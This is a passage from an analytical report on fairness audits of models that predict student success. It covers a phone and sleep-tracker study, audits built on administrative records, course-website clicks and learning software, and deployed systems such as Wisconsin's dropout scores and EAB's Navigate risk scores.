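Each participant wore a Fitbit, which tracked movement and sleep but not heart rate. Xu and colleagues list the features that can be calculated from such records, including total time asleep or in bed and the number and length of spells asleep, restless and awake. For the logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues reduced the week's data to averages and standard deviations. A bar worker who sleeps five hours on five working nights and nine hours on the other two gets an average of 6.1 hours and a standard deviation of about two hours. A student who goes to parties on those five nights could get the same values.

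For a feature called "dorm duration", the researchers labelled a campus map by hand and used phone locations to work out how long each student spent in dormitories. The study had no door log, but this feature, like a door log, partly records who lives on campus.

Time at home was a separate feature. The rule that Zhang and colleagues used to find a student's home fails for the bar worker because she gets in too late at night. One of the definitions in the released dataset uses the place a person visits most between eight in the evening and eight in the morning. That rule would find her home, because she is there every night and at the bar on only five, but it would still record that she spends fewer hours at home than her classmates. Xu and colleagues also report that 14.5 or 23.2 per cent of the data on time at home is missing, depending on the definition.

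Besides the phone and Fitbit data, the researchers had each student's grade average from the winter term and answers to three kinds of survey. Before the term, students answered questions about their mental and physical health, major life adversities, social media use and mobile phone company. In short surveys twice a week, they reported on mood, stress, substance use and unfair treatment. A demographic survey covered race, first-generation status, financial background and personality.

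Zhang and colleagues list the demographic answers among their data sources and state that all three models used the same sources and features. They do not report removing race, first-generation status or finances before fitting the models. The models may therefore have used these traits directly, in which case the audit does not measure the effect of sleep and location records alone. The study also cannot show what happens when protected characteristics are left out.

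### Three models and last term's grades

The simplest of the three models was a logistic regression. Because struggling students were the smaller group, the researchers balanced the data with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial members of the smaller group by blending real ones. This helps a model detect rare cases but raises its risk scores. In the 2018 sample, a student with a real risk of 23 per cent would get a score of about 50 per cent, so an advisor could not treat the score as the student's actual risk. The researchers tested the regression by predicting each student's result with a model fitted to all the other students of the same year.

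The second model was a neural network that processes the week day by day and detects patterns across neighbouring days. If a day's value was missing, the researchers copied the student's value from the day before or, failing that, the day after, so data from a night the student worked could be used for a night off. They tested the network on a fifth of the students, about 38 people, and averaged the results over five runs. The third model extended this network for use on a new cohort of students.

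The regression correctly classified 91 per cent of students in 2018 and 89 per cent in 2019, and the network 95 and 90 per cent. Predicting success for everybody would have been correct for 77 and 68 per cent. The table compares the regression with a more demanding baseline, a model that uses only each student's winter grade average. The counts are reconstructed from the published rates. Predicting the same outcome for everybody gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

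| Year and model | Struggling students missed | Successful students flagged needlessly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, winter grades only | 5 of 43 | 39 of 145 | 0.81 |
| 2018, regression | 16 of 43 | 0 of 145 | 0.81 |
| 2019, winter grades only | 20 of 63 | 45 of 133 | 0.67 |
| 2019, regression | 15 of 63 | 6 of 133 | 0.86 |

In 2018 the two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, but the one using only winter grades missed 11 fewer struggling students and wrongly flagged 39 more students. A university offering tutoring might have preferred that model, despite the needless offers. The regression ranked students better, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.83, so a lower cut-off could have identified some of the students it missed. In 2019 the regression made fewer errors of both kinds.

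The 2019 advantage is large, but it is unclear whether phones and sleep trackers produced it. The regression also used winter grades and many survey answers, including students' assessments of their own academic performance. David Creswell and colleagues found a small effect in their sleep-tracker research, which gives little reason to think that sleep accounts for much of the advantage.

The reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high. The researchers tried different ways of preparing the data on the 2018 students, so the 2018 results partly reflect choices that happened to suit that group. They then used the same procedure unchanged in 2019, which is a fairer test. But in an appendix on the regression, they acknowledge leakage, meaning that information about the test students reached the model before it made its predictions. Leakage tends to make a model look better than it will be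 on new students.

### Phone company, pain and time at home

Regression lets anyone inspect the weight on each feature. In 2018, the student's mobile phone company ranked fourth in importance. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts in a table with those expected if two things were unrelated, gave 17.1 with a p-value below .01, so the link between phone company and struggling is unlikely to be due to chance. The test is less reliable when some counts are very small, as they may be here, with 43 struggling students spread over several companies.

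Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phone company reflects income. If so, the model still had a signal much like one they had removed. They had dropped the data on app use, which would have identified Android users, but kept the survey question about the phone company. In Tschantz's terms, the ranking shows the proxy's use but not its capacity, which the researchers could measure by testing how well the phone company predicts the answers about financial background.

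An advisor probably can't do much with this feature directly, since changing phone company will not raise a student's grades. It could still help an advisor find students who are short of money, but only if the advisor knows that the feature is a stand-in for money.

Illness affected the predictions more directly, since students who reported that pain disturbed their sleep got lower ones. A tracker might record the same restless night for a student in pain and one with noisy neighbours, but their survey answers would differ. This information is useful if a flagged student gets medical help, but if she loses her funding because of the flag, she is penalised for being in pain.

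Time spent at the places where students live raised a student's predicted grade at some hours and lowered it at others. The study divided the day into four six-hour blocks, and the bar worker is out for most of the evening block, from six to midnight, whenever she has a shift. If evenings at home raise the prediction, she loses that advantage five times a week, and if they lower it, she benefits from being at work. Neither effect has anything to do with how well she studies.

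Other research on these participants links the same kinds of behaviour to unfair treatment and depression. According to an abstract on the research website Make4all, a study of the 209 first-years found that on days when students reported unfair treatment, they spent less time in bed, were more physically active, used their phones more in the morning and made more calls in the evening. Some of these changes lasted into the next day. Since the grade models use one week of data, a single incident could noticeably change a student's averages.

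Xu and colleagues found that students with more depressive symptoms slept less, unlocked their phones more often at night, moved around less and spent more time at home. The strongest correlations were only slightly above 0.1, so no single feature reveals much about a student's mental health. A model combining dozens of features could reveal more, and the grade models were also given the results of a depression questionnaire.

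### The audit by race and first-generation status

The researchers audited their models by race, first-generation status, gender and sexual orientation. The race comparison puts African-American, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander students in one group and everyone else in the other, so it would not show a gap between Asian and white students.

The paper gives rates instead of numbers of students, but the rates for the 2019 regression can be converted to counts. The regression correctly predicted success for 95.5 per cent of the 133 successful students, which is 127. Of all its predictions of success, 89.4 per cent were right, so it must have made 142, including 15 for students who went on to struggle. It flagged the other 54 students as likely to struggle, six of them wrongly. The group sizes and the published audit figures show how these errors were divided among the groups. All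 the counts in the table are reconstructions.

| Group in 2019 | Struggled | Flagged | Struggling students missed | Successful students flagged needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority students (23) | 12 (52%) | 7 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Other students (173) | 51 (29%) | 47 (27%) | 9 of 51 (18%) | 5 of 122 (4%) |
| First-generation (58) | 26 (45%) | 22 (38%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 2 of 32 (6%) |
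| Not first-generation (138) | 37 (27%) | 32 (23%) | 9 of 37 (24%) | 4 of 101 (4%) |

The regression comes close to demographic parity by race. It predicted success for 16 of the 23 minority students (70 per cent) and 126 of the 173 others (73 per cent). But minority students struggled far more often, so with similar flag rates the model missed half of the 12 who struggled, compared with fewer than a fifth of the other struggling students. If it had missed both groups at the lower rate, it would have caught about ten of the 12 and flagged 11 of the 23 minority students, or 48 per cent. That would have been better for tutoring but would have clearly violated demographic parity.

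The results by first-generation status show the opposite pattern. The model missed 23 and 24 per cent of struggling students in the two groups, but it flagged 38 per cent of first-generation students and 23 per cent of the others. Most of those flags were right, 20 of 22 for first-generation students and 28 of 32 for the rest. An auditor checking demographic parity would object to the treatment of first-generation students but not of minority students, and an auditor comparing the shares of struggling students missed would conclude the opposite.

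If a flag leads to an offer of help, the main concern is the six minority students the model missed. If it leads to something being taken away, first-generation students would lose it more often than others, though mostly when the model correctly predicted a low grade.

The gap by race could have several causes. When the regression predicted the result of a struggling minority student, its training data included only 11 other struggling minority students, compared with 51 struggling students from the rest of the sample. If the signs of trouble differ between the groups, as in the invented dormitory where students return late for different reasons, the weights will mostly fit the larger group. Missing data or differences in the survey answers could also have contributed. Six missed students are too few to tell these explanations apart.

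### One student more or less

Each of the 12 struggling minority students changes that group's missed-student rate by eight percentage points. If the model had caught one more of them, the rate would have been 42 per cent, and if it had missed one more, 58 per cent. Each of the 51 other struggling students changes their group's rate by only two points.

A shuffling test shows that the gap by race is fragile. If the 15 missed students were spread at random among the 63 who struggled, six or more of them would be minority students about 3 per cent of the time, which meets the usual standard for a real difference. Had the model caught one more minority student, the figure would be 8 per cent and would not meet that standard. The researchers also audited four traits, and four independent comparisons would have roughly an 11 per cent chance of producing at least one result as rare as 3 per cent.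 The gap is a good reason to study more students, but it does not prove that the model works worse for minority students in general.

The nearly equal rates for first-generation and other students are no more certain. With 26 struggling students in one group and 37 in the other, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about 21 percentage points, so the true gap could be large in either direction.

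A single student can also determine whether a model passes the four-fifths rule, a legal rule of thumb. The model left 62 per cent of first-generation students unflagged, compared with 77 per cent of the others. If a flag is a disadvantage, the disparate impact ratio is 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. One more flag on a first-generation student would lower it to 0.79. The audit by sexual orientation depends on even fewer people. Only five of the 21 gay, lesbian, bisexual and other non-heterosexual students in 2019 struggled, so each of them changes any rate calculated from those five by 20 percentage points.

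The neural network is harder to audit than the regression. A test on a fifth of the 2019 sample would include on average two or three struggling minority students, so missing one of them could raise the missed-student rate from zero to 50 per cent. Repeating the test with different students helps, but the whole sample has only 12 struggling minority students.

### Income, disability and depression

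Zhang and colleagues did not check whether prediction errors differed by income or disability, although the phone company and the pain answers suggest that both influenced the predictions. The demographic survey had asked about financial background, so they could have compared errors by income without collecting new data.

The data released by Xu and colleagues record a disability for five of 155 participants in 2018 and 21 of 218 in 2019. These totals differ from those in the grade study because the two teams selected participants differently. If the 21 disabled students in 2019 struggled at that year's average rate, about seven would have struggled, and each one the model missed would add about 15 percentage points to the group's missed-student rate. An audit by disability could therefore reveal only an extreme gap, but it would still be worth doing because step counts and walking time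 can mean something quite different for a student with a mobility impairment or chronic pain.

An audit would be easier for students with depressive symptoms, because they would be a larger group than minority or first-generation students. In 2019, about 43 per cent of participants in the released data had at least mild depressive symptoms at the end of the term. The same share of the grade sample would be about 84 students. Even if only the average share of them had low grades, that would be about 27 students, and one student would change a rate calculated among those 27 by less than four percentage points.

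### A new year's students

The audited regression could not have produced its flags in the first week of the 2019 spring term, because the researchers predicted each student's result by fitting it to the end-of-term grades of the other 195. A university would have to fit the model to data from an earlier year. When the researchers tried this, fitting a regression to the 2018 students and applying it to those of 2019, it predicted that every student would succeed.

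This regression classified 68 per cent of the students correctly but missed all 63 who struggled, and its balanced accuracy was 0.5. Like the useless method in the law school data, it has no gap between any two groups, so an auditor who looked only at the gaps would rank it above the regression that found 48 of the 63.

Between the two years, the base rate rose from 23 to 32 per cent and the researchers changed some of the survey questions. The participants were no longer all first-years, and only about a fifth of the 2018 participants took part again.

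Methods that detect depression from the same project's behavioural records also work poorly on data from a different year. Xu and colleagues tested 18 methods on data from 2018 to 2021. When they fitted a method to the earlier part of each student's records and tested it on the later part from the same year, the best balanced accuracy was 0.69. When they fitted the methods to three years and tested them on the fourth, the best result was 0.55, and the method that had reached 0.69 fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. Even for students who took part in more than one year, the best method reached only 0.57 when tested on a different year.

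Part of the difficulty is that each year's records look different. A simple model trained on a small sample of participants identified which of the four years a day's data came from 91 per cent of the time. The pandemic, which affected the last two years, explains some of this but not the failure between 2018 and 2019. Individuals' records are also distinctive. After seeing 50 days of each participant's data, another simple model matched new days to the right one of 705 yearly records 46 per cent of the time. A grade model fitted to fewer than 200 students may therefore learn the habits of particular people more than any general sign of trouble.

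Zhang and colleagues designed their third model for this problem. It learns to predict spring grades from the 2018 students' data and, at the same time, winter grades from both years' data. The university already has winter grades when the spring term begins, so the model can learn from the new students' first-week behaviour without their spring grades. The researchers report that each of their three models had mixed results across fairness, ease of explanation and performance on new students.

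If a student's winter grades were low because she was ill or working nights, the network learns to associate her habits with low grades before the spring term has properly started. The network also needs a previous term's grades, so it cannot help students in their first term, when a transcript is least informative and an early warning might be most useful.

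## Audits of other student-prediction models

In the University of Washington study, a single student could change the missed-student rate for minority students by eight percentage points. Other researchers have audited prediction models on much larger samples, from about 2,000 students to more than 100,000, using school grades, surveys, clicks on course websites and answers to online exercises. These data don't record when a student sleeps or comes home, so a university can't use these audits to estimate how large the gaps would be in a model built on door swipes. Course-website records are the closest to door-swipe data, because a student's job, health and internet connection all affect when and how often she logs in.

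### Administrative and survey records

*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) audited models that predict whether a student will finish a bachelor's degree. The data came from a nationally representative American survey of people who were in the tenth grade in 2002. The researchers kept only those who went on to a four-year college and counted them as successful if they had a degree eight years after they should have finished high school. The 27 inputs included demographic traits, family circumstances, school grades and characteristics of the high school, such as the share of pupils who got free or reduced-price lunches.

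The researchers tried four types of model, which were right about 77 per cent of students on average. The table shows the results for one of them, a random forest. The figures in the last two columns are approximate and were calculated from the published rates.

| Group | Left without a degree | Successful students flagged needlessly | Struggling students missed | Flags that are right | All predictions that are right |
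|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 27% | 6% | 73% | 63% | 76% |
| Black | 44% | 19% | 33% | 74% | 75% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 21% | 28% | 66% | 76% |
| White | 28% | 12% | 65% | 53% | 73% |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, but the share of correct predictions hardly differs between groups. The random forest was right for about three-quarters of each group. It more often wrongly predicted failure for Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate, and success for White and Asian students who did not.

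If a college used these predictions to decide whom to admit, Black and Hispanic applicants would bear most of the harm. If it used them to offer support, most of the White and Asian students who needed help would not get it.

Different base rates explain only part of the gap. Black students left without a degree about 1.6 times as often as White students, but the model flagged them more than twice as often. According to Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, college entrance exams predict performance better for White and Asian students than for Black and Hispanic students. Colleges also seldom have data on factors that may matter more to minority students, such as family support or the atmosphere on campus.

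Hansol Lee and René Kizilcec found a similar pattern in 2020 in a model that predicted whether students at an American university would get at least the median grade in a course. Among students who did, the model more often wrongly predicted a below-median grade for those from racial minorities and for men.

Universities outside the United States may lack the data for such a comparison. In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues studied 2,457 first-year students at a private university in Japan, where institutions rarely record race, family income or first-generation status. They instead used four facts the university did know, which were whether a student was male, belonged to one particular department, had entered through a sporting or cultural route, or came from a low-ranked high school. They called the 315 students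 with at least two of these traits "at-risk". In the first term, 42 per cent of this group had a grade average below 2.0, compared with 16 per cent of the other students.

A logistic regression fitted to data from the start of the degree had an AUC of 0.71 for the at-risk group and 0.75 for the rest. The researchers then added 33 scores from a test of skills such as teamwork, planning and coping with stress, which all first-years take three weeks into the term. The AUCs rose to 0.72 and 0.76, so the gap between the groups stayed almost the same.

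Part of that gap may come from how the researchers formed the group. All four traits were also inputs to the model, and they help it tell strong students from weak ones across the university more than within a group whose members nearly all share them. A random forest reversed the gap, with an AUC of 0.74 for at-risk students and 0.67 for the others. The researchers trust this result less because the random forest's risk scores for the other students poorly matched those students' actual results.

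The logistic regression's calibration is more worrying. At-risk students with low risk scores did badly more often than those scores implied, and adding the 33 extra measures did not fix this. An advisor relying on the scores would overlook students whose difficulties do not show in an application form.

Some models use family background openly. *Enhancing Fairness and Explainability in Student Performance Prediction Using Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Hou and Chen, 2026) uses records from Portuguese secondary schools. Parents' education was among the strongest influences on the models' predictions, along with study time and earlier grades. Before bias mitigation, the demographic parity gap was 15.3 per cent.

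### Clicks on course websites

Renzhe Yu and colleagues (2020) tested whether fairness depends on the source of the data. They studied 2,093 students in ten online introductory science courses at a large American public university. They predicted whether each student's course grade would be above the class median, and whether the student's grade average in the following year would be above the median classmate's. They built separate models from three sources: university records of background, school grades and entrance exams; website records of clicks and time spent in the first half of the course; and a survey about study habits. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

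| Data | Course grade | Next year's average |
|---|---|---|
| University records | 62% | 60% |
| Website clicks | 60% | 61% |
| Survey | 53% | 56% |
| Records and clicks | 67% | 65% |
| All three | 68% | 64% |

None of the models was very accurate, given that guessing would have been right about half the time. Models that used clicks did about as well as those that used university records, but made different mistakes. The models that used university records wrongly flagged successful students more often if they were from low-income families, from underrepresented minorities or the first in their family at university. The click models mostly avoided this, but missed struggling women more often than struggling men. When predicting the following year's average, they also missed more of the struggling Asian, Hispanic and first-generation students.

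Yu and colleagues suggest that students from different backgrounds may use the website in similar ways and still have different chances of success. A hypothetical course shows how a model would then miss struggling students. Suppose the course has 100 better-off and 100 low-income students, and the model flags the 40 in each group who rarely open the website. Among the better-off students, 30 of those flagged struggle, as do 10 of the other 60, so the model misses 10 of 40 struggling students, or 25 per cent. Among the low-income students, 32 of those flagged struggle, as do 30 of the other 60 because they are short of money or work long hours. The model misses 30 of these 62 struggling students, or 48 per cent.

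This is the opposite of the invented dormitory, where low-income students came home late more often and the model flagged more of them. A behavioural record can hurt a disadvantaged group in two ways. If the group behaves differently for reasons unrelated to study, the model flags more of its members needlessly. If they behave like other students but face extra obstacles, the model misses more of those who are struggling. Sleep and door records could cause either problem, depending on the campus.

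When Yu and colleagues combined clicks with university records, the model's errors mostly resembled those of a model that used the records alone. Removing one background trait, such as sex, barely changed the results. The researchers think this is because students who are disadvantaged in one respect are often disadvantaged in another. They tested only for errors that went against traditionally disadvantaged groups, so a model that treated men worse than women would have passed.

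*Interpretable Models Do Not Compromise Accuracy or Fairness in Predicting College Success* compared five types of model using the same kinds of data for nearly 2,000 students at a public university. Simple models such as logistic regression were not necessarily less accurate than complex ones. A university that wants to see how much weight its model gives to late-night logins does not have to accept worse predictions.

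*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in Models for Predicting Academic Performance of Filipino Students* (Švábenský, Verger and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit of website behaviour, found no gap between groups of students. Its data were 48.7 million records of what 5,986 students did on the course website of Ateneo de Manila University in 2021 and 2022. Pandemic rules kept students off campus, so they worked from home, some in regions with slow internet connections. The researchers computed 27 features, such as the number of files a student opened and the time between visits, and used them to predict whether each piece of graded work would score below average.

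The researchers expected the models to work worse in poorer regions. Their best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.75 overall and between 0.74 and 0.77 in each of five groups: Manila, the rest of Luzon, Visayas, Mindanao and students abroad. But region is a crude measure of disadvantage. Manila accounted for 84 per cent of the students whose location was known, and a region that large contains both rich and poor households. The researchers had no data on income, so they grouped together students in the same city even if one had a laptop and fast broadband and another had a borrowed phone. A university might also flag the groups at different rates despite their similar AUCs, as in the invented dormitory.

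### Learning software

Software that sets exercises records what students do in even more detail. Cock, Saltini and colleagues studied two such programs in *Investigation of behavioral Differences*. In the first, 254 vocational-school pupils in one European country used a simulation of how solutions absorb light. In the second, 1,746 middle-school pupils in two countries played TugLet, a game in which they work out the strength of cartoon figures from tug-of-war contests. For each program, the researchers trained a neural network on the pupils' actions, without data on where the pupils came from, to predict who needed help.

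The network for the simulation performed about equally well for pupils from two language regions. The network for TugLet performed less evenly across two countries, with nearly the same AUC in both but F1 scores that differed by more than 0.1. It missed more of the struggling pupils in the smaller and richer country, and needlessly flagged more of the capable pupils in the larger and poorer one. Cock and colleagues describe this as a bias in favour of the smaller country, although they state the reverse in one sentence of their results. If flagged pupils get extra teaching, struggling pupils in the smaller country are more likely to miss it.

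The researchers looked inside the networks to find the cause. One inner layer of the TugLet network produces 16 numbers for each pupil. Among pupils with the same level of understanding, 15 of the 16 differed between the two countries. Within the larger country, none differed between pupils who understood the game and pupils who did not. The network had learned to recognise a pupil's country from how they played, and relied on this at the expense of predicting understanding.

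Cock and colleagues conclude that too few examples of a behaviour can do more harm than too few members of a group. The smaller country supplied 27 per cent of the pupils, but its pupils had more distinctive habits, and these dominated what the network learned. Balancing a university's data by race or income might not solve this problem. If night workers' door records are unusual enough, a model might learn to recognise night work but learn little about which night workers are struggling.

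*Accuracy Is Not Enough* audits a more common kind of software, which predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. In data on 118,971 pupils' answers to mathematics questions, all four neural networks predicted less well for pupils entitled to free school meals or related support, a standard British measure of poverty. AUC was 1.8 to 2.3 points lower (on a scale of 100) for these pupils than for others. The differences between boys and girls were tiny.

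The most accurate network had the largest gap by poverty. Its component for question difficulty raised its overall AUC by about four points. When the researchers removed that component, both the gain in accuracy and the extra unfairness disappeared. A model can therefore become more accurate and less fair even when it has no information about family income.

### Why the audits disagree

An audit's result depends partly on which groups researchers compare. In the Philippine data, grades were similar across the regions, so by Chouldechova's equation the model could have passed every fairness test. In Japan, the researchers formed the at-risk group partly from the university's records of who had done badly. The base rates there were 42 and 16 per cent, which by the same equation made some gap between the groups close to inevitable.

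Merging groups can hide differences in how a model treats them. When Gándara and colleagues combined Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into one category, they could no longer see that some of their models treated Black students worse than Hispanic students.

The audited models also predict different outcomes. Finishing a degree within eight years depends on money, family and health over a long period, whereas a score on next week's quiz depends more on whether the student has done the reading. Researchers sometimes have to change the outcome to make a useful comparison. Besides the school data, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* used 166,875 pieces of coursework from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. Nearly 96 per cent of them had reached the pass mark of 40, which left too few failures to compare, so the researchers raised the threshold to 70. Their results therefore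 concern who gets good marks rather than who fails.

Different fairness measures can give different results for the same model and data. Among the school pupils, the equalized odds gap by poverty was about 0.09 for all four networks. An auditor using only that measure would find them about equally fair, but the AUC gap was largest for the most accurate network.

Finally, small samples can hide real gaps or produce false ones. In the simulation that Cock and colleagues judged to be fair, the F1 scores of the two language regions also differed by about 0.1, but the smaller region had 76 pupils, so the difference could be due to chance. The contrast between the fair simulation and the biased one may be partly due to sample size, since one sample was seven times the size of the other.

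The Philippine audit shows the opposite danger, of seeing unfairness that may not exist. Besides AUC, Švábenský and colleagues used MADD, which compares the spread of the model's predicted probabilities in one group with the spread among all other students. It runs from 0, for identical spreads, to 2. For the random forest it was 0.14 for the 4,816 students in Manila, 0.17 for the 580 in the rest of Luzon, 0.31 for both the 138 in Mindanao and the 131 in Visayas, and 0.55 for the 49 abroad. The value never falls as the groups get smaller, and MADD, like ABROCA, tends to rise by chance in small groups. The 0.55 may therefore reflect the small number of students abroad rather than unfairness.

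### Audits by income and disability

Whether an audit can say anything about income or disability depends on what the institution wrote down. The table lists what each audit compared.

| Audit | Data | Income or poverty | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gándara and colleagues | National survey | Family circumstances were inputs, but not compared | Not compared |
| Yanagiura and colleagues | University records, skills test | Not recorded | Not in the data |
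| Yu and colleagues (2020) | University records, clicks, survey | Low-income students compared | Not compared |
| Švábenský and colleagues | Clicks | Not in the data | Not in the data |
| Cock and colleagues | Actions in two programs | Only a richer and a poorer country | Not compared |
| *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, school pupils | Answers to mathematics questions | Free school meals compared | Not in the data |
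| *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Open University | Coursework | Area deprivation compared | Compared |

The last audit found a clear gap between poorer pupils and others in the school data, but no significant gap between students from poor and average areas in the Open University data. These results may not conflict, because the two datasets measure poverty differently. Entitlement to free school meals describes a pupil's own family, while the deprivation index describes a neighbourhood, where some households are much better off than others. The school test data also contained about 250,000 predictions for poorer pupils, while the Open University test data contained fewer than 9,000 for students from poor areas. The margin of error around the Open University's ABROCA reaches 0.016 to 0.018, depending on the network, which is almost as large as the gap among the school pupils.

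Kizilcec and colleagues also had income data when they audited dropout predictions at a large American university in 2021. *Testing AI fairness in predicting college dropout rate* (Fleischman, 2021) describes this as the largest audit of a college AI system at the time. It covered sex, race and family income, and the researchers found no benefit from removing these variables. McConvey and colleagues had data on each student's funding source at the Ontario college. Zhang and colleagues had asked students about money but did not compare errors by income.

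Evidence on disability is even scarcer. At the Open University, 327 of the 3,965 students in the test data had a recorded disability, and none of the networks predicted significantly worse for them. This is weak reassurance because each student contributed only seven or eight predictions. Disability was also recorded only as yes or no, so a student with dyslexia and one with chronic pain fall into the same group even if a model works well for one and badly for the other.

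Švábenský and colleagues report that the models in a 2021 British study by Vaclav Bayer and colleagues predicted success slightly better for the majority group in every comparison, including the one by disability. Neither study had records of sleep or movement. A student in pain may submit her coursework on time but spend far more of the day in bed than her classmates, so a model that would treat her fairly using coursework data could flag her needlessly if it used data from a sleep tracker.

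## What happened where prediction systems were put to use

An audit of past records can measure how often a model is wrong, but not what staff do when it flags a student or how the student reacts. Researchers and reporters have studied these responses in systems that schools and universities ran. Most of the systems used grades, attendance and background, so the studies are better evidence about the effects of flags than about sleep or door records. The two cases that come closer to behavioural data are a card-swipe project at the University of Arizona, which was still only research in 2018, and a group of apps that take attendance by detecting students' phones.

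### Wisconsin's dropout scores

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the system used attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test scores, together with the pupil's school and demographic traits. It scored each pupil from 0 to 100 and labelled them high-risk if their score plus its margin of error, usually about three points, was below 78.5. High-school counsellors used the labels to decide which new pupils to look at first.

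Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the risk scores of about 215,000 pupils with their later graduation records. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those at moderate risk and just under 70 per cent of those at high risk. The department labelled about 11 per cent of pupils high-risk and 6 per cent moderate. At these rates, about 68 of every 1,000 pupils would not graduate on time: 33 of the 110 labelled high-risk, 10 of the 60 labelled moderate and 25 of the 830 labelled low-risk. The high-risk group therefore included about half of the pupils who did not graduate on time, but more than two-thirds of the pupils in that group did.

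Two Black high-school students from the state, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, give a similar figure in *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), published by The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology. The article reports that nearly three-quarters of the predictions were wrong. This can only refer to predictions that a pupil was high-risk, because those for low-risk pupils were nearly always right. The article adds that the system was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils.

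Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. The scores were too pessimistic for everyone, but less so for non-White pupils. Among pupils with an actual 80 per cent chance of graduating, White pupils scored about 35 and non-White pupils about 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils with the same risk. The pattern was similar for disabled pupils and those entitled to free or reduced-price lunches, who would also wait longer than equally at-risk classmates.

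Both findings can be true, because they concern different errors. Suppose a model flags 60 of 1,000 White pupils, 45 of whom graduate, and 300 of 1,000 other pupils, 195 of whom graduate. The flags are then wrong for 75 per cent of the flagged White pupils and 65 per cent of the other flagged pupils. But if 940 of the White pupils and 800 of the others graduate, the model has wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the White graduates and 24 per cent of the other graduates. Which error matters more depends, again, on whether a flag brings help or lower expectations.

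### Did the high-risk label help?

Perdomo and colleagues used the cut-off as a natural experiment, known as a regression discontinuity design. A pupil just below the line and one just above it are nearly identical, but only the one below gets the high-risk label, so if graduation rates jump at the line, the label is the likely cause. The researchers compared 1,888 pupils within about one point of the line, in the roughly two-thirds of districts where staff looked at the scores at least once a year.

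The label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated five percentage points. That would be a large effect, roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of two points to a gain of twelve, so the label may have had no effect. The estimated effect of moving a pupil from low to moderate risk was smaller, at about two points, and just as uncertain. Estimates for non-White pupils and for those entitled to free or reduced-price lunches fell in the same range.

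The experiment covers only pupils near the cutoff, so its estimate does not apply to a pupil with a score of 30, who may need much more than a counsellor's attention. It also does not show what help schools gave. Todd Feathers, the reporter behind The Markup's investigation, requested a state study of how middle-school principals used the scores. In his request, *WI DPI and Midwest REL DEWS study*, he quotes a 2016 working paper that describes the link between the scores and any intervention as "not as strong as it could be". A weak link would explain a small effect even if the scores were accurate.

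### School data instead of individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether schools needed individual scores. They fitted one model to all the state's data on each pupil, and another only to facts about the pupil's school and district, such as school size, average test scores and local incomes. They then compared the 11 per cent whom each model put at highest risk among 40,000 pupils whose records they had not used for fitting.

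| Pupils at highest risk | All data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Each list has about 4,400 names. If help raised every listed pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, either list would add about 220 graduates, and the researchers conclude that the simpler method works as well. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that help benefits all pupils equally, except those already very likely to graduate. But the list based on all the data includes more pupils who would otherwise not graduate. If help instead enabled one in seven such pupils to graduate, that list would add about 245 graduates and the simpler method's list about 201.

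School data predict so well in Wisconsin because its districts are sharply divided by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 per cent of all dropouts. A pupil's school is therefore also a strong proxy for race and poverty, but a state can send money or teachers to a whole school without labelling individual pupils. Targeting whole schools misses struggling pupils in good ones. About 10 per cent of the test pupils had less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating under the fuller model but were not on the school-based list.

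Perdomo and colleagues caution against assuming the same result in places such as New York City. A single university cannot copy the method directly, because all its students attend the same institution. The nearest equivalent might be extra teaching in courses that many students fail, which would not require records of students' sleep or movements.

The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction wrote that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs, and it did not mention race. In August 2026 its website still listed the scores as unavailable.

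### Race as a predictor in advising software

Universities often get similar scores from an outside company. In *Major Universities Are Using Race as a High Impact Predictor*, Feathers reported that more than 500 American universities used risk scores from Navigate, a product of the education research company EAB. According to The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), Feathers obtained documents from the University of Houston, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Texas A&M University. The software rated Black students high-risk at up to four times the rate of White students.

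The Markup had totals for each group but not individual students' later results. Its figures therefore show that flag rates were unequal, but not whether the flags were less accurate for Black students.

EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020) describes the Milwaukee model, which predicts whether a student will return the next term. EAB fitted separate logistic regressions for students at different stages, using records of people who had enrolled since 2006. EAB called a predictor "high impact" if it accounted for more than 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Race was a high-impact predictor for students who had not yet enrolled and for those on their first day, but a lesser predictor for students who had earned credits. First-generation status was a lesser predictor at every stage.

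Another high-impact predictor was the number of credits a student was taking that term. Some students take fewer courses to make room for paid work, so the model's predictions could reflect whether a student has a job even without door-access records.

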